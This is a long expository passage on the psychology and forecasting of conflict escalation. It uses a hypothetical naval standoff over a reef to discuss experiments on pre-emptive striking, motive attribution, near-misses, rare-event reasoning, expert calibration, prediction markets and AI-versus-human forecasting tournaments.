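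At the reef, the northern government could close 30% of the fishing grounds and consider itself generous for leaving the other 70% open. A southern government that regarded all of the grounds as its own would see only that 30% had been taken. Keysar concluded that taking escalates (Medical Xpress, *The more you take the more you lose*, 2008). The players were students and people in downtown Chicago, so the pattern may differ elsewhere. *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied how people in East Asian and North American settings differ in repaying good and bad treatment over time.

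### Striking first

Fear of an attack can lead to one even when neither side has anything to gain. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, showed this with a game. Two strangers each receive 1,500 yen and have one minute in which they may press a button. If neither presses it, both keep all their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, reduces the other's total by 1,000 yen, and disables the other's button. Nearly half the players pressed. When only one player had a working button, one person in 26 pressed it, so spite or boredom can't explain much of the result. The researchers attribute the rest to fear, which they inferred from this comparison and did not measure.

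The payoffs in *The Preemptive Strike Game* suggest that players could reasonably expect each other to want to strike, though Simunovic writes that they could not. Let q be the chance that the other player tries to strike, c the cost of striking and D the damage from being struck, and suppose that if both try to strike, each is equally likely to be first. A player who holds back loses qD on average. A player who tries to strike loses c if the other holds back, and otherwise has an even chance of losing c or D. Striking is the better choice if q is greater than 2c/(D + c). With the original payoffs, this threshold is only 18%. Later experiments used other payoffs, so the threshold can be compared with what people did.

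| Experiment | Damage from being struck (yen) | Striking pays if q is above | Share who struck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,000 | 18% | Nearly 50% |
| Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, one against one | 400 | 40% | About 40% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) | 500 | 33% | 19% |

In the original 2013 game, a player who correctly forecast how others would behave would have made more money by striking. Players were right to fear a strike because so many others shared that fear. In the 2017 version, with 176 students, most players held back, and the minority who struck were too pessimistic. Better forecasting would have helped that minority but not the 2013 players, who needed a reason to trust each other.

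In the 2017 experiment, the researchers divided players into groups by their taste in paintings. Players struck members of their own group as often as members of the other, which goes against the idea that people attack because they dislike outsiders. In the 2016 experiment, with 399 students, some players formed teams of three and had five minutes to discuss what to do. Teams facing other teams struck about as often as individuals facing individuals, and teams facing a single person struck about twice as often. These results go against the idea that attacks happen because a lone decision-maker panics. Mifune and colleagues had not predicted the higher rate against single people. They suggest that the teams had more to lose in total, or wrongly assumed that a person facing three opponents would be frightened enough to strike first.

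### One rule for us, another for them

People seem to hold different theories about what would change their own side's behaviour and what would change an opponent's. Rothbart and Hallmark (1988) described two invented nations that were both developing weapons, and asked participants to imagine being the defence minister of one of them. Participants then rated how well various threats and friendly gestures would work on each country. They thought coercion would be relatively more effective on the opponent than on their own side. A second experiment, in which participants only imagined being citizens, gave the same result.

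The two sets of ministers can't both be right that threats work better on the other side than on their own. A northern admiral may know that her government would respond to a second southern frigate by sending a third frigate of its own, yet still expect the south to back down if the north sends a second frigate.

A similar asymmetry appears when people explain why each side fights. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked American Democrats and Republicans, Israelis, and Palestinians how much each side was motivated by love of its own group and by hatred of the other. A representative sample of 497 Israelis rated their own side at 3.10 for love and 2.30 for hate, and the Palestinians at 2.23 for love and 3.27 for hate. The 1,266 Palestinians also saw more hate than love in the other side, but rated their own side's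 motives almost equally, at 3.34 for love and 3.29 for hate.

In a different sample, Israelis who attributed more hatred to Palestinians were less willing to negotiate, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and doesn't show which attitude came first. The researchers then tested a remedy on 331 Americans, offering half of them money for judging the other party's motives accurately. The unpaid group rated the other party at 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love, while the paid group rated it at 4.35 for hate and 4.70 for love. This may mean that people can understand their opponents when they have a reason to try. It may also mean that participants took the offer of money as a hint about which answer the researchers thought was right. The paid group became somewhat more optimistic about a resolution, although in this study people's views of the other party's motives had almost no relation to their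 willingness to negotiate.

### Several rounds at the reef

Each of these experiments isolates one error, but the errors could combine. Suppose the south has four ships at the reef, the north has two, and each government wants exactly as many ships as the other. A new ship takes two weeks to arrive. In week 1 the northern admiral orders two. In week 2 they have not arrived, so she still sees a gap of two and orders two more. By week 4 she has six ships against the south's four.

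The southern admiral now makes the same mistake, and by week 7 he has eight. The north has ten by week 10. If the northern admiral had counted the ships already under way, the build-up would have ended in week 3 with four on each side. (Sterman's players took about a third of their outstanding orders into account, so people like them would overshoot by somewhat less.)

Each admiral knows that their own ships are there to protect fishermen, but suspects that the other side's are there out of hostility. Neither sees the surplus as a miscalculation. Each also expects pressure to work on the other side, so when the south responds with more ships, the northern admiral will probably decide that she has not applied enough pressure and send more.

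Suppose each reply is 20% stronger than the move it answers, about half the rate in the finger-pressing experiment. Strong reactions like this make Richardson's arms race unstable. The moves are twice as strong as at the start after four replies, and nine times as strong after twelve. Someone who took only a fifth of the exponent into account would expect them to be one and a half times as strong after twelve. An admiral who makes this error will see little point in stopping early, when stopping is still easy. The error does not by itself make her more aggressive, and she may even send fewer ships because she expects little growth.

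By this stage, armed ships are manoeuvring at close range, and a captain who fires first might disable the other ship. If being hit is ten times as bad as firing, the calculation from the original button game applies, and a captain who thinks there is even an 18% chance that the other will fire has reason to fire first. Each captain also knows that the other is making the same calculation.

This chain of errors predicts far more runaway conflicts than have occurred, since many crises end without violence. Either governments make these mistakes less often than the participants did, or something interrupts the chain before the last step.

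### Would governments do better?

Most of the participants were students, and they played for small sums. Players in the beer game each put a dollar into the pot, and the most anyone could win in the 2017 button game was about nine dollars. But it isn't clear that higher stakes would remove the errors. Payment changed how Americans judged the other party's motives, but in earlier studies it didn't stop people underestimating growth. Incentives may help mainly when people already know how to do better and haven't made the effort. The studies of motives had representative samples of people living through a violent conflict, so their results are harder to dismiss as student behaviour, though the respondents were not the ones giving orders.

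Staff and computers should help most with projecting growth, since a junior officer with a spreadsheet can easily project a 20% increase per round over twelve rounds, though finding out that the rate is 20% is harder. They may help less with delays. A navy knows where its own ships are, but players in the beer game also had their past orders written down in front of them and still took only a third into account. Sterman reports that the same swings appear in real supply chains, where managers have staff, experience and a strong financial interest in avoiding them. This suggests that the error persists outside the laboratory but doesn't prove it, because real supply chains also have other causes of instability.

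Time to deliberate may help less than one would hope. The teams in the button game had five minutes to talk, and in every condition they struck at least as often as individuals facing individuals. Five minutes is far less than the days a cabinet may have, but it is not so different from the time available to a ship's captain. Experiments with officials, who bring training and institutional habits to the decision, test this more directly.

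The largest difference between these experiments and real crises is probably communication. The beer players were not allowed to coordinate, and the strangers in the button game could not promise each other to hold back, but governments can usually do both. The northern admiral can tell the south that the two ships due on Thursday are the last, which would solve the delay problem at once if the south believed her. The south might not believe her, because both sides in a contest like Schelling's have reasons to mislead. The laboratory results therefore seem to apply best to crises where contact has broken down or events move faster than messages.

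The button game also makes the first striker completely safe from retaliation, which real attackers seldom are. A northern captain who fires first may disarm one southern ship, but the rest of the southern navy can still fire back.

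## Studies of judgement with few or no past cases

A northern admiral with thirty years at sea has experience that the students in most laboratory experiments lacked, but whether it helps her judge a standoff depends on what kind of experience it was. The psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his career studying how well experts decide under pressure, while much of Daniel Kahneman's work consisted of experiments in which intuition went wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but mostly agreed.

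### When experience produces good intuition

Klein and his colleagues first studied commanders of firefighting crews. Most commanders under time pressure considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. The commanders recognised the kind of fire, thought of an action that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan, and they considered another only if they couldn't easily fix the first. This worked because they had learned patterns over more than ten years and could tell, for example, when a house was likely to collapse.

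Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could also tell which babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular babies identified a range of signs, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Later studies found that people in military command also decide much as the fire commanders did, so it would be a mistake to dismiss an experienced officer's hunch just because she can't justify it.

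Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular, with stable links between signs a person could notice and what happens next. The person must also have an adequate opportunity to learn those links, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, good players lose many hands, but their skill improves their results over time.

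| | Is the environment regular? | Is there enough opportunity to learn? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fire commander | Fairly, because burning buildings usually give early signs of danger | Yes, from many fires with quick results |
| Weather forecaster | Yes for temperature and rain | Yes for daily weather, less so for rare events such as hail |
| Leader in a crisis between nuclear powers | Perhaps for the next move, hardly at all for the long run | No, because such crises are few and none has ended in nuclear war |

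A leader in a nuclear crisis is the hardest to classify, because the crisis has elements of both warfare, which Kahneman and Klein group with poker, and long-term political events, which they consider effectively unpredictable. Even if such crises are as regular as poker, no leader has faced enough of them to become good at handling them.

Most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements about a conflict, but feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous. Success with the short-term questions can make them overconfident about the long-term ones. Their confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is, so several weak reports that repeat one another can make an analyst very sure.

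Klein puts more weight on experts' ability to notice, even in unfamiliar situations, that a case doesn't fit any pattern they know. An experienced captain at the reef might see at once that a southern ship is behaving strangely. That is a valuable warning, but she can't predict from it what the ship will do next.

Statistical rules often do better than people where the regularities are weak, mainly because they apply the same weights every time. In a review of 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine, mechanical predictions were more accurate than clinicians' judgements in 63 and less accurate in 8. But Kahneman and Klein point out that building such a rule requires conditions that are unlikely to change and a body of similar cases. A crisis between nuclear powers meets neither requirement, so the shortage of cases limits statistical rules as well as human experts.

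### Feedback that misleads

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and kind when it is accurate and plentiful. He introduced wicked environments with the story of a physician at a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who became known for diagnosing typhoid early. The physician felt patients' tongues and predicted the disease, and he was always right because he was infecting them with his unwashed hands.

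An admiral who sends a frigate to meet every southern ship could have the physician's problem, because any ships the south sends in response will seem to confirm that the south is hostile. Ten years of this would make her more confident but no more accurate. A weather forecaster doesn't have this problem, because her forecast doesn't change the weather.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the cases people learn from with the cases they later have to judge. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have performed. If the local university lowers its standards without the manager noticing, his experience will also be outdated. Similarly, a government that always avoids the most dangerous confrontations can't learn from them, and an officer who studied the southern navy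 under its previous government may misjudge the present one. More experience of the same kind might not help, because the mismatch is systematic.

One remedy is to give people better experience through simulation. Hogarth and Soyer let people watch simulated outcomes of chance processes one after another, and these people then gave fairly accurate answers to probability questions that others usually get wrong. However, building such a simulation requires knowing the true probabilities, and nobody knows them for a nuclear crisis.

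### Rare events in a small sample

Even accurate feedback can mislead someone who has seen only a few cases. If 5% of crises end badly, a person who has seen ten has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never having seen one end badly. She would need to see 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad ending.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested how this affects decisions. They gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons, drew sample outcomes from each for as long as they liked, and then made one choice that counted for money. In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with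 72% of those who had sampled.

The students who sampled typically made about 15 draws in total from the two buttons. Across all problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen it less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did.

People who learn from experience tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are, while people who read a description tend to choose as if such events were more likely than they are. Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports that the gap averages 13.3 percentage points for events with a probability of 5% or less.

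Fox and Hadar, as cited in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013), object that this effect is statistical rather than psychological, because people can't give weight to an event that their sample doesn't contain. The objection is largely right. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning*, analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but that some gap remained even when sampling error was almost absent. People may also give too much weight to recent events. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%.

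These were choices about small sums of money, whereas nuclear war is extreme as well as rare. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment in which people underweighted a rare outcome less when it was also extreme, although rarity had the larger effect. People who have lived through a disaster may instead become more cautious. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers drove much more cautiously for at least two months after a severe collision, before some of the risky driving returned.

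The gap could cause an honest disagreement in the northern cabinet. An officer who has been through ten peaceful standoffs may feel that the danger is negligible, while an adviser who has read that 5% of standoffs end in shooting may be alarmed. The officer is probably underweighting the risk, but the adviser may be overweighting it. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that experience of this kind helps to explain why South Koreans stay calm about North Korea's missile tests, which numbered 147 between 1984 and March 2020. That calm may be reasonable when another test happens, but the tests are weak evidence of what North Korea would do in a war.

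### Disasters that almost happened

A near-miss is an event in which chance helped prevent a disaster. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes an experiment in which students and people working for NASA rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near-miss about as highly as the successful one, although only luck separated the near-miss from failure.

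In further experiments, people who knew of a near-miss felt safer and made riskier choices than people who did not, but they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. After a narrow escape, an admiral might therefore still report a 5% risk of shooting but behave as if the risk had fallen, so asking her for a number would not reveal the change.

How people respond to a near-miss depends largely on how they interpret it. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes between "resilient" near-misses, which people take as a sign that they can cope, and "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. People are more likely to take precautions after vulnerable ones. If a northern frigate loses its steering and passes twenty metres from a southern ship, the captain could report that both crews avoided a collision or that they nearly had one. Both reports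 would be true, but the second would probably make headquarters more careful.

Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that professional risk experts also became less cautious after near-misses. The effect isn't universal. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. According to Dillon, a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this false alarm played only a minor role in whether people evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that year.

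Organisations can also miss evidence of risk because near-misses go unreported. Peter Madsen, a business professor, studied two decades of unmanned NASA flights and found that near-misses were less likely to be reported in periods when NASA put less emphasis on safety (described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, 2014).

A navy can learn more from near-misses than from a count of disasters. Suppose twenty patrols at the reef have produced four near-collisions and no shooting. If one near-collision in twenty leads to shooting, the risk of shooting is about 0.2 × 0.05, or 1% per patrol. The admiral would need other evidence for the one-in-twenty figure, perhaps from other disputed waters, but without the near-misses he or she would have only a count of zero shootings from which to estimate the risk.

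### What zero disasters can prove

If each crisis carries the same risk of disaster, p, and the outcome of one has no effect on the next, the chance of getting through twenty crises without a disaster is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance is 82% if the risk per crisis is 1%, 36% if it is 5%, and about 5% if it is 14%. By convention, statisticians working at the 95% level reject only values that would make the record less than 5% likely, so twenty crises without a disaster are still compatible with a risk as high as about 14% per crisis.

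For n crises, the highest compatible risk is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Crises without a disaster | Highest risk per crisis still compatible with the record | Laplace's estimate for the next crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.3% |

The 14% is only an upper limit. One way to estimate the risk is the rule of succession, proposed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If every level of risk seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance of disaster in the next crisis, after n crises without one, is 1/(n + 2). Hertwig and Wulff apply the rule to someone who has lived near Mount Vesuvius for twenty years. It would make her more than 99.9% sure that the next day will be safe, even if the volcano is about to erupt that day.

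The answer also depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose one adviser puts the risk of disaster at 1% per crisis, another puts it at 10%, and a leader initially finds them equally credible. After twenty crises without a disaster, she should consider the first adviser nearly seven times as credible as the second. Her combined estimate for the next crisis should still be about 2.2%, more than double the first adviser's figure, and more than half of it comes from the possibility that the second adviser is right.

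Real crises are not independent, because they often involve the same governments, leaders and warning systems. A single cause may therefore have kept the peace in many of them. If the twenty crises involved only four pairs of leaders, and each pair's caution determined the outcome of all its crises, there would be only four independent trials. The highest compatible risk would then be 53%.

Crises also differ from one another. If only two of the twenty brought the rivals close to using nuclear weapons, the other eighteen provide little evidence about that danger, and two cases alone are compatible with a risk of up to 78%. Governments also change between crises. After a scare they may improve their communications, which would make the next crisis safer than earlier ones, or they may decide that the rival always backs down, which would make it more dangerous. The number of nuclear crises that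 ended without war is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, which leaves room for experts to disagree widely about nuclear risk.

### Reasoning from one case

When there are too few cases for a base rate, people often reason from a single past event that resembles the present one. Green and Armstrong (2004) report in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* that the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong concluded that most decisions early in the Vietnam War were based on forecasts derived from analogies.

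If Vietnam was another Korea, American troops could stop an invasion from the communist north, and the main danger was that China would intervene. Officials who compared it instead to France's defeat in Indochina in 1954 would see a struggle against foreign rule that outside troops would probably lose. Either way, an official could use a single analogy to judge what the enemy would do, how far the war might spread and what sending troops would achieve, although these are separate questions and one past war is weak evidence for any of them.

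An analogy can also determine which of Jervis's two models the admiral applies, even when the evidence fits both. A comparison with July 1914 suggests a spiral, while a comparison with the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler's demands, suggests that the south needs deterring.

Green and Armstrong suspect that people look for an analogy that supports the forecast they already favour, and stop once they have found it. They describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Officials relied on the British port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site and did not look for others. Stewart and Leschine objected in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

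People may know of better comparisons and not think to use them. Kahneman once worked with a team designing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members predicted that they would finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced member to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up, and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. The team took eight years. The method of structured analogies builds on this by asking experts for as many similar cases as they can think of, but a leader facing the first crisis of its kind may have only loose comparisons to choose from.

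## Forecasts of conflict scored against what happened

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, disguising those an expert might recognise. In one, two neighbouring countries had moved troops to their common border, and the downstream country was threatening to bomb the upstream country's new dam. Experts read a description of no more than two pages and chose among three to six possible outcomes. The equivalent for the northern admiral at the reef would be predicting the southern government's next decision, the narrowest of the judgements she has to make.

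### Thinking about a conflict and acting it out

An expert using structured analogies first describes every similar case she can think of. She lists how each case resembles the present conflict and how it differs, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and notes which of the possible outcomes it matches. An administrator then follows a fixed rule and forecasts the outcome of the case the expert rated most similar. If the admiral rated an old fishing dispute 7 and a border war 4, the forecast for the reef would be the outcome of the fishing dispute.

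Choosing at random would have been right 28% of the time. Experts using their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, and forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. That rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Using a rule to derive the forecast from the experts' analogies, rather than leaving that step to the experts, seems to have helped. In 22 instances an expert's personal forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies, and only 25% of those forecasts were right, against 45% for the rule. However, four other reasonable rules that Green and Armstrong tried afterwards were right only 39% or 40% of the time, so the 46% may slightly overstate the method's accuracy.

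Kesten Green also studied simulated interaction, in which people act out the parties to a conflict and their decision becomes the forecast. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes a New Zealand electricity company whose executives played the managers of the generating companies in a new market. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected of the real market that the company ignored the exercise. According to one of its managers, the exercise's forecast turned out to be right. The method needs many people because each group produces only one forecast. In Green's first six conflicts, 933 players produced 158 forecasts.

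*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) reports results from students role-playing the same eight conflicts that the experts had judged. Before presenting the results, Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners what they expected. Their median guess was that game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, would be right 50% of the time and student role-players 40%.

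| Who made the forecast | Right across all eight conflicts | Right about the dam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (random choice) | 28% | 33% |
| Students, unaided | 31% | 51% |
| Game theorists | 31% | 75% (of 8 forecasts) |
| Experts, unaided | 32% | 50% (of 8) |
| Experts, structured analogies | 46% | 92% (of 12) |
| Students, simulated interaction | 62% | 90% (of 10) |

Role-players did better than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. Role-players may do better because a person thinking alone has to imagine each reply, whereas in a simulation another player makes it. An officer who plays the southern defence minister may also discover how reluctant she is to back down, which she would probably not have guessed from the northern side.

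The evidence about war is much thinner. The 1975 dam dispute between Iraq and Syria was the only military conflict of the eight. The others included a nurses' pay claim, a corporate takeover and a sit-in by artists. Without the dam dispute, the average falls to 39% for structured analogies and 29% for unaided experts. The dispute also ended without a war, so a method biased towards predicting compromise would have got it right because of that bias. The ten simulations can't rule this out, because they all covered this one dispute.

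*Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compares 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices for eight real conflicts, and concludes that nobody should use expert judgement to predict decisions in conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, and those with more experience did no better than those with less. That conclusion seems too strong for a real crisis. A specialist on Syria who reads a disguised two-page summary can't use her knowledge of Syria, which is the main reason a government would consult her.

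### How sure officials are, and how sure they should be

Green's studies measured whether forecasts were right. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, examined how confident officials are in their judgements. Between 2015 and 2023, he surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners attending defence colleges in Canada, the United States and Europe. Nearly three-quarters were serving in the military. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgements.

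When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

The statements that the officials rated more likely were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. A person who says 90% when the true rate is 57% can expect a score of 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or 0.35. Saying 60% would give her a better expected score of 0.25. Friedman found that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

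They also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman tested this by giving some officials a statement and others its reverse. For example, one group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and another estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two groups' average estimates should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110% on average.

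At the reef, this would make the wording of a question matter. Officers asked for the chance that the standoff will end in shooting might say 45%, while similar officers asked for the chance that it will end peacefully might say 65%, which implies a 35% chance of shooting. If the lean is equally strong in both groups, the best estimate is 40%. A staff that asks whether the south is preparing to attack will lean towards yes, and so will a staff that asks whether a second frigate will deter it, so the bias can make people more fearful or bolder depending on the question.

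### Two minutes of training

Before the survey, Friedman had some of the officials, chosen at random, spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, which was better than the 0.291 of those who had not read it. Friedman also cites an experiment by Megan Kelly and David Mandel in which longer training, a set of six instructional videos, made intelligence analysts' judgements more accurate.

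The improvement takes little effort to achieve, but the trained officials still did worse on average than someone who always says 50%. About nine-tenths of the gain came from the officials being less certain, so the training did little to help them tell true statements from false ones. An admiral who had read the same information would probably trust her first impression of the south less but be no better at recognising a standoff that is about to turn violent. The officials also answered immediately after reading, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

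Friedman advises officials who think something is unlikely to put its chance closer to 40% than to 10%. This would have improved estimates in his survey, where statements that officials rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. But it would make forecasts of rare events far worse. If one crisis in a thousand ends in nuclear war, a forecast of 1% is already ten times too high, and the advice would raise it further. An overconfident forecaster should move towards the base rate, which is near 50% only for some kinds of question.

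Only a minority of the survey's judgements, 2,546, were forecasts, such as whether Iraqi forces would retake Mosul within six months. Officials were even more overconfident about these, though this may be only because the questions were harder. Officials judging a statement about defence spending also face no opponent who reacts to what they do. The survey therefore measures officials' quick intuitions about world affairs, which bear on escalation only indirectly.

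### Analysts who were not sure enough

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found the opposite bias in real intelligence work. They scored 1,514 forecasts that fifteen Canadian government analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011 about the Middle East and Africa. In one, an analyst gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The analysts were on the right side of 50% for 94% of the forecasts. Their average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who always gave the overall rate at which the forecast events occurred would have scored 0.240.

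The forecasters Mandel and Barnes studied were mainly too cautious. Events they considered likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this afterwards by making the forecasts more extreme, for instance by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. This cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Friedman's officials needed the opposite correction, with forecasts of 90% lowered to about 60%. A government that applied either correction without first measuring its own forecasters' accuracy could easily make their forecasts worse.

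Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. The Canadian analysts were specialists writing about their own regions, while Friedman's officials answered questions on many subjects. The analysts consulted colleagues, and a manager reviewed each forecast before it went out. They also chose what to forecast, so they could leave out questions they had no idea how to answer, which people taking a survey can't do.

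Mandel and Barnes emphasise accountability as an explanation for the analysts' underconfidence. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials, and a confident mistake has serious consequences. This fits the study's finding that analysts were more cautious about important questions. Another possible explanation is that the questions were easy, since people are often underconfident about easy questions. Mandel and Barnes doubt this because the analysts were more underconfident about the harder forecasts. That is reasonable, but 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%, so even the harder ones may not have been very hard. The analysts were not randomly assigned to have their work reviewed, so the study can't show how much review contributed to their underconfidence.

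Smaller American studies cited by Friedman had mixed results. Nicholas Miller found that 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation were quite overconfident at first but later improved. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. Probably no single bias describes intelligence analysts in general. An officer with a few minutes to judge a report works in conditions closer to those of Friedman's survey, while a team with a week to write an assessment works in conditions closer to those of the Canadian division.

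Mandel and Barnes did not score the Canadian analysts' conditional forecasts, which had the form "if X happens, then Y is likely" and made up about 15% of the statements in the analysts' reports. Forecasts of this kind would help the admiral most, because he needs to know what the south will do if the north sends a second frigate. The analysts' high accuracy on other forecasts doesn't show that they were good at conditional ones.

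### From expert surveys to tournaments

Philip Tetlock began collecting probability forecasts from political experts in the 1980s, most of them about the next one to five years. Specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields, or a simple extrapolation from base rates, on matters such as changes of leader and policy. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject the common summary of these results, that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. They also scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists had been better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had been rushed, so Tetlock and colleagues treat the results as a starting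 point.

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, used forecasting tournaments instead of surveys. More than 2,000 volunteers made nearly a million forecasts about international politics, and the project called a small group of unusually accurate people superforecasters. The volunteers as a whole were only moderately overconfident. Events to which they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time, whereas 62% of the statements that Friedman's officials rated at 95% were true. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the two groups answered different questions and had different amounts of time. An hour of online training, assigned at random, made volunteers more accurate.

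### Markets and the base rates of crises

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 30 cents, the traders collectively give the event about a 30% chance. In *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi compared a market on geopolitical events from 2023 and 2024 with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities without trading. They describe their study as the first evidence on the accuracy of a real-money market for such events, so it is too early to say when a government should prefer a market to a poll.

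In *Revenge of the Experts*, Rao (2026) argues that having money at stake doesn't help if traders start from a bad base rate. The obvious rate, how often a given pair of countries fights in a year, is almost zero, because most pairs have nothing to fight about. A trader who starts from that rate will think nearly every warning is exaggerated. Rao recommends starting from what happens once a crisis has begun, and gives figures for crises since 1945.

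| Crises since 1945 | Share that reached serious clashes or full-scale war |
| --- | --- |
| All | About 42% |
| Began with violence | 61% |
| Began with a non-violent military move, such as a show of force | 19% |
| Began with a verbal, political or economic act | 23% |
| Leaders saw a threat to their country's existence | 69% |
| Leaders saw a lesser threat | 37% |

The standoff at the reef began with patrol boats and concerns fishing grounds, so it belongs in both the 19% row and the 37% row. The admiral can't average the two figures, because the rows group the same crises in different ways. She needs the rate for crises that fit both descriptions, and there are fewer of those. The 19% also doesn't show that sending ships is safe, because governments may make shows of force mostly when they expect the other side to give way.

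Even the choice of starting date could change a forecast. In the Hague Centre's count, which goes back to the end of the First World War, 45% of crises passed without any violence, compared with roughly a quarter in Rao's data. Using Rao's data instead would raise the first estimate of the chance of some violence at the reef from 55% to about 75%.

Rao doesn't test whether traders neglect these base rates. If they consistently did, someone who knew the rates could make money by correcting the price, and the error should shrink. This correction is less effective when few people are trading or when an insider or a manipulator is moving the price. Rao acknowledges that better base rates would not solve those problems.

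### AI against the best human forecasters

AI systems have now almost caught up with the best human forecasters in general tournaments. Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, or "bots", on the same questions. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

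| Tournament | Score of the AI team |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. For spring 2026, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could really have been ahead. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer. A team of the ten best bots nearly drew with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a navy that buys an ordinary system shouldn't expect it to perform as well as the best.

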